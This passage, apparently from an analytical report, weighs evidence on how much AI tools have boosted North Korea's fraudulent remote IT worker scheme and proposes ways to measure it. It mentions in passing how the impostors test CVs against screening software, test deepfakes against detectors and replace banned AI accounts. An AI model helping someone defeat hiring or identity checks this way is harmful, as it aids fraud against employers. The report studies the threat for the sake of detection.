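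The range of employers has widened more than the range of jobs. Half of the organisations in Okta's 2025 data were outside the technology industry, but the workers still overwhelmingly wanted software jobs. Healthcare companies mostly interviewed them for jobs building mobile apps, customer service systems and electronic records. Tilley blames weak hiring controls and cheap contract labour at health firms that build apps for patients. The spread into healthcare is largely a result of healthcare companies hiring more programmers.

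A smaller number have moved into other occupations. Conant and Tilley found applicants for bookkeeping, payroll and payment processing jobs, and Huntress caught one worker in sales and marketing. Tilley considers civil engineering an opportunity for spying as well as wages, because companies pass technical plans to remote contractors. Fortune reports that workers have posed as architects, engineers and heating specialists and used AI to help produce blueprints and municipal approvals. Those jobs are the clearest sign that AI is extending the scheme to work that North Korea does not train its programmers to do, although the article includes neither a count of cases nor any employer's opinion of the blueprints.

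### The case that AI changed a great deal

CrowdStrike saw the workers use AI at each step from inventing a persona to answering colleagues on Slack, and Okta (2025) reported the same from its own research. According to Fortune's account of the CrowdStrike findings, most of the workers' success came from automation. CrowdStrike also saw workers look for face-swapping applications and pay premium prices for deepfake subscriptions during their operations. These payments are better evidence of the tools' value than free sign-ups would be.

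Tilley said the workers check their CVs with recruiters' software and also test their applications against deepfake detectors. Impostors may therefore be able to test their applications against a popular screening product before they apply to an employer who uses it.

AI probably helps most with the volume of applications. The Nisos cell averaged about 28 applications a day per operative. If tailoring one by hand took 20 minutes, 28 would take more than nine hours, leaving little time for interviews. With a CV generator, an operative can review and send them in a fraction of that time. Teams sent copied applications in bulk before AI, but employers can ignore those more easily than a CV that matches each line of the advert.

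Anthropic made the strongest claim, arguing in August 2025 that AI had removed the bottleneck of elite training. If so, North Korea's workforce should have grown, because the country has far more untrained young people than trained programmers. The headcounts show no sign of growth. They are rough and would miss untrained people whom teams hire in other countries, but a government that had escaped its main limit on recruitment would be unlikely to have fewer workers abroad than in 2021.

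### The case that it changed less

The scheme was large before the AI tools existed. Michael Barnhart, an investigator at DTEX, told Fortune that it took off when companies turned to remote work during the pandemic. The UN panel's estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year goes back to 2018, more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay's scheme ended the month ChatGPT was released, and the Wang and Chapman operations were already running by then.

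The workers use AI at every stage, but many honest applicants use it too. An impostor with a polished CV competes against others with polished CVs, which cancels part of the advantage AI gives him. AI helps a person who writes poor English more than one who writes well.

Microsoft has called AI a force multiplier, which is a more modest claim than Anthropic's. The term implies that AI makes people more productive but that teams still need them. This is consistent with the FBI's finding that teams are hiring more human helpers and passing more of the work to freelancers.

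Evan Gordenker of Palo Alto Networks explains the subcontracting differently. He told Fortune that the teams had so much work that they had to pass some of it on, and that programmers of similar ability were cheap in India and Pakistan. If he is right, AI could be a cause of the hiring, because a CV generator helps a team win more jobs than its members can handle, and the team then needs more people to attend meetings and write code. The use of AI and the number of paid helpers would then increase together.

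The revenue figures are consistent with some increase in productivity. The UN panel's numbers imply that each worker brought in between $62,500 and $150,000 a year. The monitoring team's numbers for 2024 imply between about $109,000 and $552,000, because it counted fewer workers and estimated more revenue. That increase would be large, but the ranges overlap and the two bodies used different sources. The same change would also appear if the monitoring team had missed some workers or the workers' teams had hired more subcontractors.

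### What other criminals did with AI

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) provides a comparison outside North Korea. It examines how members of underground cybercrime communities have taken up AI, and whether AI has let unskilled people into cybercrime or changed how the business works. The study draws on a database of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages written over more than 15 years.

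They found little of either. Skilled members used chatbots in place of older aids, such as reference sheets and code copied from the web. Beginners got less out of AI coding tools than out of ready-made scripts. AI made the most difference in work that criminals had already largely automated, including manipulating search results, running fake social media accounts and some romance scams. The researchers also saw AI's effect in the writing of approach emails.

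This is a useful test of Anthropic's claim because it draws on what criminals say to one another, whereas AI companies can observe only their own users. Hughes and colleagues are wary of reports from security vendors, who have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. The same caution applies to CrowdStrike, Okta and Anthropic, which supply much of the evidence about AI in the worker scheme.

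The study provides limited evidence about fraudulent employees, partly because the researchers deliberately excluded state actors and serious organised crime. They also explain that beginners had little use for AI coding tools because cybercrime relies on scripts that others have already written. A fraudulent employee cannot rely on such scripts, because his manager gives him a new task every few days. His work is ordinary web development, which is what companies design AI coding tools to do. AI should therefore help a weak North Korean programmer more than it helps a beginner on a hacking forum.

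Hughes and colleagues' findings on logistics apply better to hiring fraud. They argue that many criminal businesses fail to grow because of dull administrative work, such as managing customers and moving money. A fraud team has the same kind of work in managing applications, personas and calendars, and investigators have found AI used in all three. The study also predates the second half of 2026, and Anthropic later reported that AI carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations it described. Skilled hackers running agents differ from forum members, but the study does not measure what the tools can do now.

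### Separating AI from remote work and better detection

Remote jobs multiplied from 2020, ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and from 2022 governments and security firms taught employers how to spot this fraud. Each of these changes would increase the number of known cases, so a rise alone cannot show which one was responsible.

The simplest improvement would be to date each case by when the worker was hired instead of when the employer found out. Better detection turns up old hires along with new ones. If a security firm's 320 cases included many people who had started in 2021 or 2022, much of the 220 per cent rise would come from companies looking harder. If nearly all had started within the past year, the growth would more likely be real. Firms that investigate these cases must already know the start dates.

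A large company keeps years of applications, and it could also run today's checks on those from 2019 to 2026, then divide the number of suspect applications each year by the number of remote jobs it advertised. An increase in suspect applications per remote job after 2022 could not be due to growth in remote work or changes in detection methods. It could still reflect a larger North Korean workforce. Old applications also contain fewer of the log-in traces that investigators now rely on.

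The teams' own files would give the best evidence of how much AI adds. Some collections that investigators hold, such as Group-IB's archive and the cell manager's files at GitLab, contain material from before ChatGPT's release. A researcher could use such records to compare how many applications, interviews, offers and dollars each person produced before and after the team adopted AI. Comparing teams that adopted it at different times would be especially useful, because they faced the same job market and the same alert employers.

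Account bans could also serve as an experiment. When OpenAI or Anthropic closes a team's accounts, employers who know that team's personas could check whether its applications fall in number or quality over the following weeks. A clear drop would show that the team depended on the model, but the absence of one would be harder to interpret because the team might have opened new accounts immediately.

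None of this would establish how many fraudulent workers there are, because all of it starts from known cases. To estimate the number, researchers would have to choose companies at random and verify in person the identity of every remote worker, including those hired through agencies. Such a survey would be expensive and would still miss a helper who shows up with a genuine passport and lets someone else do the job.
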